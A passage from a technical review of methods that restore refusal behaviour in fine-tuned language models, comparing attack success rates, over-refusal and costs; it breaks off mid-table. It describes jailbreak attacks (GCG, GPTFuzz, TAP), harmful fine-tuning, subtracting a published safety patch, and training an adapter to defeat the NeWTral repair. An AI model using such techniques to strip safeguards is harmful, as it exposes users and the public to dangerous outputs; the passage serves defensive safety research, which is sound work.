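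Fine-tuning changes the layer where a model's refusal direction is easiest to find, from layer 14 to layer 13 in the medical Llama model. Chhabra and colleagues tested several combinations of direction and layer, without Π, and measured how often the same automated attack succeeded. The original model's direction worked best when added in the layer where refusal was easiest to find after fine-tuning, lowering the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's direction, added in the same layer, lowered it only to 25%.

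On harmful requests, the layer's output along the refusal direction fell by about a quarter after fine-tuning. Almost all of this loss came from changes in the inputs it received from earlier layers, rather than from changes to its own weights. SPECTRA therefore repairs refusal in a different place from where fine-tuning weakened it, compensating for the weaker signal from earlier layers and leaving the damage there in place.

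### Results on medical, legal and financial models

Chhabra and colleagues repaired five public models that other people had fine-tuned, three based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two on Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the ASR before and after the repair. The first column of results covers plain harmful requests from the model's own field, and the others cover three automated attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, GPTFuzz varies attack templates written by people, and TAP uses another language model to rewrite the request.

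| Model | Own field | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% |
| Llama, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 58% → 0% |
| Llama, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% |
| Gemma, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% |

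The repair worked well on both Gemma models and the medical Llama model, but it helped the Llama models for law and finance much less. On finance requests, the Llama model improved by only 2 replies out of 142. The GCG test was fairly demanding because the researchers searched for new strings to use against the repaired models.

SPECTRA reduced harmful answers in the models' own fields of medicine, law and finance, where gains matter most to an owner, even though it used no safety data from those fields. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened a general tendency to refuse, which the models could still apply to specialist requests.

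Only one of the five models had clearly stopped refusing some ordinary harmful requests. On 100 requests from AdvBench, the ASR before the repair was 0% for all three Llama models, 1% for the medical Gemma model and 21% for the financial one. SPECTRA lowered both Gemma rates to 0%. Most of the other results therefore show increased resistance to attack or better coverage of a specialized field. The AdvBench scores may make the repair look slightly better than it is, because some of the prompts used to calculate *r* came from the same collection.

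The repair had little effect on the models' abilities. Eight scores on medical, legal and financial tests changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. The financial Gemma model had the largest loss in general ability, with its score on a reading test falling from 91% to 86%. The researchers tuned α and ρ separately for each model, so an owner should expect to test several versions.

### Over-refusal after SPECTRA

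Chhabra and colleagues measured how often each model refused 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. SPECTRA changed the refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Among the other repairs they tested, SafeMERGE raised the rate by 11 to 19 points, and ROSI, another rank-one edit, raised it by 6 to 10.

The low figures for SPECTRA are encouraging but inconclusive. Few of Alpaca's everyday instructions sound alarming, and the researchers had also taken the harmless prompts for calculating *r* from it. The comparison also omits safety scores for the other methods, so they may simply have been stronger repairs. An owner should run a test such as XSTest before relying on SPECTRA.

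### A removable patch for a whole model family

Han and Takahashi designed the Safety Direction Adapter for the public models in their audit. Its formula is the same as SPECTRA's without the projection:

W′ = W + λ v vᵀW

Here *v* is a safety direction of length 1, calculated the same way as the refusal direction, and λ is the strength. In the main version, each layer has its own *v*, and the patch changes the layer's two output matrices, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones.

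The added matrix has rank one, so it can be stored as a LoRA adapter, with *B* = √λ *v* and *A* = √λ *vᵀW*. The owner can load it like any other adapter and remove it if it causes trouble. Han and Takahashi calculate the patch once, from the instruct model, and add it unchanged to every model fine-tuned from that model, whereas SPECTRA has to process harmful prompts with each fine-tuned model. Calculating the patch for the small models takes about 6,000 prompts and one to two minutes on a single V100, an old data-centre chip.

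The table shows the average change in points on the audit's four axes, where higher scores are better, even for over-refusal.

| Group | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

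Safety improved in every group, but over-refusal got worse. The size of the safety gains is uncertain because the three judges often disagreed. Averages also hide failures, since three of the eight small Llama models had a lower average score over the four axes after the patch than before it.

The small Qwen models were poor candidates for this repair because they already refused too many harmless requests. The patch cut the share of these requests they accepted from 26.3% to 24.4%. Another version of the patch, which used a single direction for all layers and λ = 1, raised the cyberattack score by 26.8 points, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of harmless requests.

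Using different harmless prompts can reduce this side effect. For the main version, Han and Takahashi took them from tests of over-refusal and general ability. They then recalculated *v* with ordinary Alpaca instructions and tried the new patch on two models that the first one had made more prone to over-refusal. For a Qwen model trained on harmful data, the over-refusal score (higher is better) fell by 4.2 points with the first patch but rose by 4.5 with the new one, while the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. For Vikhr-Instruct, the Llama model that fine-tuning had made safer, the score fell by 4.8 points with the first patch and rose by 1.2 with the new one. Two models are too few for a general rule, but an owner can easily try both sets of prompts.

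### Comparison with SafetyLock and RESTA

Han and Takahashi also compared the patch with RESTA, which adds a safety vector, and with SafetyLock, which steers the model's activations while it runs. They applied each method to the same eight small Llama models at one fixed strength.

| Repair | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
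| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SafetyLock improved safety but nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models accepted. RESTA and the adapter had the same average score. The adapter scored higher on harmful requests, and RESTA was the only repair that reduced over-refusal.

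The adapter had an advantage in this test. Han and Takahashi calculated its directions from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested all three methods on the remaining 40%. SafetyLock and RESTA used data that their own developers had released. Given this and the disagreement among the judges, the adapter's 2.6-point lead over RESTA on harmful requests is weak evidence that it is safer. SafetyLock might also have over-refused less at a weaker setting.

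The researchers did not try automated attacks such as GCG on the patched models. They also warn that someone could misuse a patch by subtracting it instead of adding it, which weakens refusal. Publishing a patch would therefore give others an easy way to make the model less safe.

### Repair during quantisation

Many owners compress a model before they use it. Quantisation does this by storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. A common approach adjusts a few scaling factors and cut-off values in each layer to keep the compressed layer's outputs close to the originals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses this adjustment to restore refusal.

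They first train a linear probe for each layer of the original instruct model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the owner can reuse the probes for every model fine-tuned from the same original. They then choose each layer's scaling factors and cut-offs to minimise

loss on a harmless prompt = squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after compression

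loss on a harmful prompt = λ log(1 + e^(−s))

Here *s*, the probe's score for the compressed activations, is positive on the harmful side of the boundary. With λ = 1, the loss is 3.05 at *s* = −3, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at *s* = 3. The method thus preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts while making harmful ones easier to recognise. It needs harmful prompts but no safe answers to them.

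Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples. The average rate of harmful answers was 37.3% without a repair, 30.5% with Safe LoRA and 7.6% with Q-realign. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than a point. With 10% harmful examples, the rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for a Gemma model, which lost 2.3 points of accuracy, and from 60.4% to 5.8% for a Qwen model, which lost 1.5 points.

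Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and needed only 7 gigabytes of memory because the method processes one layer at a time. This adds little work for an owner who intends to compress the model anyway. The main tests don't measure over-refusal, however. They also don't include a model that went through ordinary quantisation, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the safety term.

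### A clean-up that uses no data

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, set out to recover general abilities that fine-tuning had damaged, and found that their method restored some safety too. It needs only the original and fine-tuned weights. They assume that the update to each matrix combines a few strong directions, which carry the new task, with many weak ones left over from the randomness of training. Their method, DG-Hard, splits the update into separate directions, ordered by strength, and removes the weak ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is

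threshold = 2.858 × median strength

If the strengths are 9, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median is 1, and the method keeps only the first two directions.

This rule suits full-parameter training, but a rank-16 LoRA update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has at most 16 directions with nonzero strength, so the median strength is zero and the method removes nothing.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of two instruct models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on harmless tasks, which could severely damage their general ability. After training on medical exam questions, the Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the clean-up recovered 88% of the loss. Across all the tasks, the models kept 97% of their task performance. The table shows the safety results for three tasks: WinoGrande (filling gaps in sentences), WikiQA (matching answers to questions) and medical exams.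 Each cell gives the rates for the original, fine-tuned and cleaned models.

| Model and task | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 96.0% → 81.0% → 94.5% | 2.8% → 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0% → 100.0% → 97.0% | 2.8% → 15.6% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, medicine | 95.0% → 99.5% → 91.5% | 2.0% → 4.4% → 1.2% |
| Llama, WinoGrande | 88.0% → 75.5% → 84.0% | 8.0% → 3.6% → 5.6% |
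| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5% → 84.5% → 87.5% | 7.6% → 4.4% → 6.8% |
| Llama, medicine | 87.5% → 79.0% → 84.0% | 7.6% → 4.0% → 5.2% |

In the four models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, the clean-up recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss. In the Qwen model trained on WikiQA, it removed most of the over-refusal that fine-tuning had caused. A patch that only strengthens refusal could not do this. After the clean-up, the medical Qwen model refused fewer harmful requests than the original. Small differences mean little here, because the original Qwen model's score varied between 95% and 97% across rows.

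The clean-up uses no information about which changes affect refusal, so it makes a model safer only if the damage lies in the weak directions it removes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found the damage in the strong directions instead in four models given short fine-tuning on harmful examples. Removing the two strongest directions brought refusal back.

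## Repairs built once and applied to many models

Han and Takahashi calculated their patch once for each original model and added it unchanged to every model fine-tuned from that original. This kind of reuse matters most to a provider that hosts hundreds of customers' models. Repairing one model takes little computing, but the search for good settings takes a lot, because it involves training 15 versions of the model and testing each on five benchmarks. At the rates worked out earlier, that is about 92 GPU-hours per model, or about 46,000 for 500 models. The provider may also have no right to use a customer's data for the repair, and it has to repair the model again whenever the customer retrains it.

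If one repair with fixed settings works on every model fine-tuned from the same original, the provider has to find the repair and its settings only once. It still has to test each repaired model, and it needs a new repair whenever it adopts a new original model, because a correction fitted to one original model's weights will not suit another's.

### TRACE: a patch trained against simulated damage

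TRACE, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, produces one LoRA adapter for each original model. The provider could train such an adapter directly on the instruct model, but that model already refuses harmful requests, so the adapter would learn little about undoing damage. TRACE therefore damages a copy of the model on purpose while it trains the adapter. Each round has two steps, where θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the patch:

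θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − a × ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers and general examples)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − b × ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals and general examples)

L is the loss used in supervised refusal training, ∇L is its gradient, and *a* and *b* are learning rates. In the first step, the provider turns the patch off and trains all the model's weights on harmful answers and ordinary instructions, as a malicious customer might. In the second, the provider freezes the damaged model, turns the patch on and trains it with refusals in place of the harmful answers. The damage builds up from round to round, so the patch has to work first on a slightly damaged model and later on a badly damaged one.

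Li and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer, making ten passes over 5,000 harmful and 5,000 general examples. The preparation took 21 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. The provider then adds φ to each customer's model, which takes 0.41 seconds and requires no data or choice of settings.

Varying the damage during training was essential. In one test, 9.6% of an unpatched model's replies were safe. The figure was 16.0% with a patch trained only on the undamaged model, 9.0% with one trained only on the most damaged model, and 100% with the full method. The general examples were also essential. When the researchers left them out of either step, the patched model repeated the same few tokens and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

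The table shows the share of safe replies before and after the patch, and the change in task score in points. Before patching, each model was trained with full-parameter updates, either on harmful examples alone or on task data with 500 harmful examples mixed in.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Task score | Qwen3.5-9B, safe replies | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18% → 100% | no task | 3% → 100% | no task |
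| 500 harmful examples | 10% → 100% | no task | 5% → 100% | no task |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11% → 100% | no task | 2% → 100% | no task |
| Summaries, part harmful | 11% → 100% | −0.6 | 2% → 98% | −0.1 |
| Database queries, part harmful | 20% → 98% | +1.0 | 4% → 94% | +0.8 |
| Mathematics, part harmful | 12% → 100% | −0.1 | 1% → 100% | −1.7 |

At least 94% of replies were safe in every case, and no task score moved by more than 1.7 points. The patch also worked after 30 passes over the harmful data instead of five, with at least 98.7% of replies still safe. This is good evidence for the low-rank hypothesis, because a rank-64 correction restored refusal after training that could change every weight.

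The size of the original damage is less certain because the estimate depends on the judge. The main judges were two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 for Llama and a similar Qwen model for Qwen. They labelled at most 10% of replies safe after the judged models were trained on 500 harmful examples. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a judge instead, it counted refusals to 58% of the requests before the patch and 96% after it. The results from both kinds of judge support the patch.

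A fixed patch may also be too strong for most customers. In the two-weight example, where the second number measures refusal, suppose that fine-tuning lowers refusal by 0.2 in one customer's model and by 0.6 in another's. A patch that restores the second customer's model must add 0.6, which leaves the first customer's model 0.4 above its original level. A real model patched this way could refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and they leave borderline requests to future work. They measured safety only after training that included harmful examples, and measured only the task score for customers with harmless data. They also trained the patch on a single refusal sentence, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", so a bank's model won't learn from it to give partial, safe answers.

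### SafeGene: one adapter with adjustable strength

One remedy for a patch that is too strong is to adjust it for each model. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, prepare an adapter for each original model and then fit one number per layer to each fine-tuned model.

The provider first makes a less safe copy of the instruct model by training it on 320 harmful examples. It then trains a rank-64 adapter on this copy to give safe answers and to match the instruct model's word probabilities on harmful requests. This training includes some harmless examples to protect other abilities. The provider then compares the average size of each layer's activations on harmful and harmless inputs, and keeps the adapter only in the 70% of layers where harmful inputs produce the larger activations.

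For each fine-tuned model, the provider adds

change to layer i = αᵢ × adapter's change to layer i

and trains only the numbers αᵢ, which start at 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there are about 20 numbers to set. This takes five passes over 64 harmful requests with safe answers and 64 examples of the customer's task. A penalty keeps each αᵢ near 1 unless the examples give a reason to move it.

The researchers tested five model families on four tasks that involved sorting texts or answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 32.2% for the original models, 39.9% after fine-tuning and 28.4% after the repair. Average task accuracy stayed at 90%. The repair brought the ASR below its level before fine-tuning, but the models still appeared to answer more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

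These rates are hard to believe. The main judge, Beaver-dam-7B, flagged 43% of replies from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models. A second judge flagged only 80 of 2,400 replies (3%) before the repair and 11 after it. The second judge was given the replies without the requests, so it may have missed some harmful answers, but that hardly explains so large a gap. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) also used Beaver-dam-7B on the same AdvBench requests, but measured an ASR of 0.2% for the original Llama-3-8B, compared with 33.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two papers must have prompted the models or scored the replies differently. SafeGene probably makes models safer, since both of its judges found an improvement, but its absolute rates are a poor measure of how safe the models are.

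Adjusting the αᵢ values helped very little. With every αᵢ fixed at 1, the attack success rate was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher and accuracy 0.1 to 0.9 points lower. A provider could therefore skip this step, which requires task examples from each customer, with very little loss of safety or accuracy.

### NeST: reusing a location instead of a patch

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses only the location of the repair. It works on neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP blocks, each with its own column of weights.

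The provider runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and records each neuron's strongest response to each prompt. A linear probe for each set of neurons learns to separate the two kinds of prompt, and the provider keeps neurons whose weight in the probe is far above average:

(neuron's probe weight − average) / standard deviation > 3

It then groups neurons that respond to the same prompts. During the repair, every neuron in a group receives the same change:

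new weights of neuron = old weights + change shared by its group

The list of neurons and groups can be reused for every model fine-tuned from the same original, but the changes must be trained separately for each one. Each training run makes five passes over about 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with helpful answers.

This training changes only 0.4 million parameters on average, but it is not quick because the error signal still has to pass through the whole frozen model. If the examples were 500 tokens long, repairing an 8-billion-parameter model would take about an hour on an H100. The shared part of the work, finding the neurons, takes little compute because it only requires running prompts through the model. NeST therefore saves a provider much less compute than TRACE does.

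Behrouzi and colleagues repaired ten public models that other people had fine-tuned for uses such as medicine, finance, role play and programming. They tested the models on 1,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 44.5% for the original models, 53.8% after fine-tuning and 0.8% after the repair, and no repaired model exceeded 1.6%. The repair examples contained only plain harmful requests, so the models had not simply memorised how to resist disguised ones.

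Behrouzi and colleagues measured side effects by applying NeST to the ten original models. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The repaired models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, but these questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples and were not chosen to sound alarming. The researchers give no task scores for the repaired medical or financial models, so these results don't show whether the repair preserved those models' specialist skills.

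The average attack success rate on the original models was 1.1% after NeST, compared with 7.6% with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. But the experiments used the same optimisation settings for LoRA and full-parameter training, although LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times higher. A better-tuned adapter might have closed much of the gap.

### NeWTral: translating an unsafe adapter

Someone who downloads a finished adapter may have neither its training data nor any safety data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) proposes NeWTral, a method for such users. It takes the adapter's weights and produces a new adapter that should have the same expertise but refuse harmful requests.

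Unlike the other repairs, NeWTral starts with adapters for base models, which were never trained to refuse. The researchers therefore define success by comparison with adapters trained on safety examples, rather than as a return to the original model's behaviour. For each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, they trained ten adapters on different datasets, then trained a safety-mixed version of each on the same data with safety examples added. Harmful requests succeeded about 70% of the time with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% of the time with the safety-mixed ones.

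The translator trains on these pairs, much as a language translation program trains on pairs of sentences. Preparing the translator for one base model takes about 160 adapter training runs, because each of the 80 adapters has two versions. The researchers kept back two pairs per field for testing.

The translator combines two networks. A cautious one moves the adapter's weights a short way towards the safe version in many small steps. An aggressive one replaces them in a single step. A third network, the router, looks at a few statistics of each adapter matrix, such as the average and spread of its weights, and chooses a share *g* for the aggressive result:

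new weights = (1 − g) × cautious result + g × aggressive result

If, for some weight, the cautious network gives 0.12, the aggressive one gives 0.30, and *g* is 0.25, the new weight is 0.165. In one model, the average *g* was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every type of matrix, so the cautious network contributed most of the result.

The mixture is necessary because neither network works well alone. The aggressive network turns all the adapters into nearly the same adapter, which refuses harmful requests well but has lost much of its expertise. Used alone, this network lowered accuracy on expert questions by an average of 23 points. The cautious network preserved expertise but left some models answering over a third of harmful requests.

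Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the full method lowered the average ASR from 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the adapters' knowledge, as measured by how closely the new answers resembled the old ones in wording and meaning. It is easy to score well on this measure, since even the aggressive network scored 67%. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret and averaged 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the safety-mixed adapters. With only 160 questions, though, each model's figure is uncertain by several points. The ASR was lowest for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models, at 5% to 11% depending on the model and the judge, and highest for the two largest models, at 17% to 29%.

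Leaving a whole field out of the translator's training made little difference. In four models, the attack success rate on the missing fields, as measured by Llama Guard 3, was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than when the translator had trained on them.

The results on other people's adapters were much weaker. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from Hugging Face, some of them made to remove refusal. The translator made 12 of them safer, but the share of harmful, coherent replies across all 14 fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Harmful replies fell from 63% to 16% for an adapter trained to give risky financial advice, but one made to remove refusal still gave harmful answers to 42% of requests, down from 80%. The two adapters that didn't improve got worse by 4 and 6 points. Five of the 14 were made for instruct models but tested on base models, so their results don't show how they would behave in normal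 use.

The translation is also slower than the paper's phrase "a single pass over the weights" might suggest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 565 seconds per adapter, while training an adapter with the researchers' methods took between 414 and 1,033 seconds. The aggressive network alone took 3.3 seconds. NeWTral's advantage for the user is that it needs no data, not that it saves computing.

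### A publisher who trains against the repair

NeWTral offers no protection from a publisher who has a copy of the translator. Arazzi and colleagues tested this by adjusting an adapter until its translated version was close to the original unsafe adapter. After translation, the adjusted adapter answered 85.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter translated without the adjustment. Cancelling about half of the translator's correction was enough to undo all of its effect.

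The attack moves the adapter's weights largely against the correction that the translator would have made, with an average cosine similarity of −0.78, while genuine safety training moves them in a direction similar to the correction, at 0.53. Someone with an earlier copy of the adapter could notice this by comparing the two versions, but the researchers didn't build a detector. A public translator therefore suits adapters whose makers were careless or published before it existed.

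A fixed patch like TRACE's would be even easier to defeat, because an attacker who obtained it could subtract it from a model in advance. Li and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the patch and the customers' weights on its own servers. Even then, a customer could submit many fine-tuning jobs to find one that survives the patch, but Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to be practical.

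### Why one patch can work when corrections differ

TRACE adds the same patch to every model, and it works, even though another finding by Arazzi and colleagues seems to rule that out. For each field, they subtracted the ordinary adapter's update from the safety-mixed one to get the correction that made the adapter safe. Between fields, the corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction can make every adapter safe.

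One repair can work on many models partly because very different changes to the weights can have the same effect. Suppose a harmful request produces the activations (1, 1), and a model refuses when their weighted sum is high enough. Adding (2, 0) to the weights raises the sum by 2, and so does adding (0, 2). The two corrections are at right angles, but either could repair the model in place of the other. So when separate training runs produce corrections at a large angle to each other, they have found different solutions, but a shared solution may still exist.

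The corrections also contain differences unrelated to safety. An adapter and its safety-mixed version had a similarity of only 0.207, even though both had learned the same field from the same data, so much of an adapter's content apparently depends on the details of its training. Subtracting one adapter from the other leaves these differences in the correction, where they could easily hide a smaller part that the fields have in common.

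The starting model also affects whether one repair can work across many models. NeWTral's base models had never learned to refuse, so each safety-mixed adapter had to learn refusal along with its field, and each could learn it differently. TRACE starts from an instruct model that already refuses. The evidence on suppressed refusal suggests that every model fine-tuned from it inherits much of the same mechanisms for recognising harm and refusing, so one patch can strengthen those shared mechanisms.

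Even NeWTral's different corrections have a common effect inside the model, which is to move activations along a single refusal direction. The researchers calculated this direction from the base model and found that translation moved activations along it by 36.7 units for plain harmful requests and 6.1 for harmless expert questions. Both papers also indicate that a correction learned from one model may not transfer, since TRACE's patch failed when it was trained against only one state of the model.

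This explanation fits the results of both papers, but it is still an inference. Adding one field's correction to another field's adapter and counting the refusals would test it directly. For now, a provider whose models all come from one instruct model has good reason to try a shared patch, but there is less reason to expect a shared patch to work on adapters for a base model.

### HyperSafe and SafetyLock: leaving the weights alone

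The remaining methods leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and act while it runs. HyperSafe adds a small side network that uses the model's activations to score each request from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

The side network has 12 layers, a quarter as wide as the main model's. The input to each layer is a mixture:

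input = μ × (main model's activations, reduced in size) + (1 − μ) × output of the previous side layer

where μ is between 0 and 1. Training a side network for every customer would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. They fine-tuned the original model on 18 different datasets and trained a side network for each result, using about 7,000 harmful requests and ordinary prompts from that model's task. The hypernetwork, which has about 230 million parameters, then learned to predict each side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activations.

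For a new model, the provider only has to run 50 prompts from the customer's task, average the activations in each layer and pass the averages to the hypernetwork. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and requires no harmful examples.

The researchers tested this on 12 datasets not used to train the hypernetwork, with models based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The average rate of harmful answers on three collections of requests fell from 19–31% to about 0.1% or less, and did not exceed 0.7% for any model. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen.

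Some needless refusals don't show up in the averages. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The side network doesn't change the answers to requests it accepts, so it must have refused at least 3.5% of these harmless stories.

A larger problem is that the side networks may refuse harmless requests that don't resemble the model's task. Each one learned to recognise safe requests from one model's task and harmful ones from a separate collection, so it could do well on both tests by refusing anything unlike the task. The results for models trained on general instructions are somewhat reassuring, because their test questions were varied and two of the three models in the Llama group lost less than half a point. But the researchers didn't test the specialised models on harmless requests from outside their field, or any model on harmless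 requests that sound alarming. An owner should run these two missing tests before using the method.

HyperSafe adds modest overhead when the model runs. The side network has 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main model, or 240 to 320 million for a model with 8 billion. It processes each request once and adds no computation to generating the answer. However, a provider with 500 customers would have to store 500 side networks, which would take up 240 to 320 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

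SafetyLock is far smaller. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) describes how it steers attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. For each head, a simple classifier learns to tell safe replies from unsafe ones by the head's activations. The provider keeps the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 24 for Llama-3-8B and 48 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and calculates for each

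safety direction = mean activation on safe replies − mean activation on unsafe replies

The method stores these directions once. When any model fine-tuned from the same original writes a reply, the method adds them to that model's activations. Each head in Llama-3-8B produces 128 numbers, so the repair for 24 heads consists of 24 × 128 = 3,072 numbers. Adding them for every token takes very little computation compared with the billions of operations the model already performs.

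SafetyLock takes little compute, but it adds the same directions whether or not a request is harmful. This may be why it nearly halved the share of harmless requests that models accepted in Han and Takahashi's comparison. Both methods require software that can read or change activations while the model runs. Like a separate adapter, neither protects a published model, because users can run the model without it.

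### What the provider pays, and when

| Method | Once for each original model | For each fine-tuned model | While the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 21 minutes of training on eight GPUs | 0.41 seconds to add the patch | Nothing extra |
| SafeGene | A less safe copy and a trained adapter | Five passes over 128 examples, which may be unnecessary | Nothing extra |
| NeST | A search for safety neurons | Five passes over about 20,000 examples | Nothing extra |
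| NeWTral | About 160 adapters and a translator | About 9 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model | Nothing extra |
| HyperSafe | 18 fine-tuned models with side networks, and a hypernetwork | 50 task prompts and less than a minute | A side network with 3–4% as many parameters |
| SafetyLock | Safety directions for 24 to 48 attention heads | Nothing beyond loading the directions | A small addition for every token |

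With a patch like TRACE's, some providers could avoid even the fraction of a second per model. The order of addition makes no difference, so

(original model + customer's update) + patch = (original model + patch) + customer's update

A server that holds one copy of the original model and swaps customers' LoRA adapters in and out could add the patch to the shared copy once, and every customer's adapter would then run on a patched model. Li and colleagues tested only models that had gone through full-parameter training, so the provider would first have to check that the patch works as well with adapters.

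## Side-by-side tests and the choice of a repair

Seth and colleagues count more than thirty published methods for preserving or restoring safety. Researchers typically test each method on a model they damaged themselves, with their own judge and choice of competing methods, so scores from different papers can't be compared. Even within one study, a method can succeed on one model and fail on another. In *CSULoRA* (2026), harmful fine-tuning raised one model's attack success rate (ASR) from 2.7% to 60.6%, and it was 62.1% after Safe LoRA was applied. On a second model, Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 4.0%.

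The fairest evidence comes from studies that apply several repairs to the same damaged models. Two such studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about repairing a model with a single refusal example.

### The one-shot paper's comparison

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and compared eight ways of protecting or restoring its safety. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 330 harmful requests, a task score based on word overlap with the correct query, and the GPU time each method added to ordinary fine-tuning.

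| Method | When it acts | ASR | Task score | MMLU | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.8% | |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8% | |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1% | 1.09 |
| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6% | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2% | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3% | 0.25 |
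| STAR-DSS | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7% | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1% | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9% | 1.33 |
| One-shot repair | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8% | 0.02 |

Four of these methods are new here. BackdoorAlign ties safe answers to a hidden trigger, ConstrainedSFT limits how far training can change the first few words of an answer, STAR-DSS uses a safety signal for each token of the training data, and DirectionAlign resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their original values.

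One-shot repair has the best or joint best result in every column. STAR-DSS restored just as much safety with almost the same task score, but it took nearly two and a half hours, compared with about a minute for one-shot repair.

The table gives limited evidence about rival repairs. Of the methods compared, only Antidote and DirectionAlign act on a finished model, and the comparison leaves out safety vectors, merging and ordinary safety adapters. The damage was also mild, since the fine-tuned model answered only about 51 of the 330 requests harmfully.

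For GPT-4.1, the ten-example repair is compared only with BackdoorAlign, which lowered the attack success rate from 12.4% to 3.9% and the task score from 100.0 to 98.4. The ten-example repair restored full safety with a task score of 99.8.

### The July 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues, who developed the reusable patch TRACE, tested one-shot repair on more heavily damaged models. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, each set from a different collection. They also trained both models on school mathematics with 500 harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of safe replies, and the last two columns also show accuracy in mathematics.

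| Repair | Llama, safe after 100 / 500 / 1,000 harmful examples | Qwen, the same | Llama, mixed mathematics: safe, accuracy | Qwen, mixed mathematics: safe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
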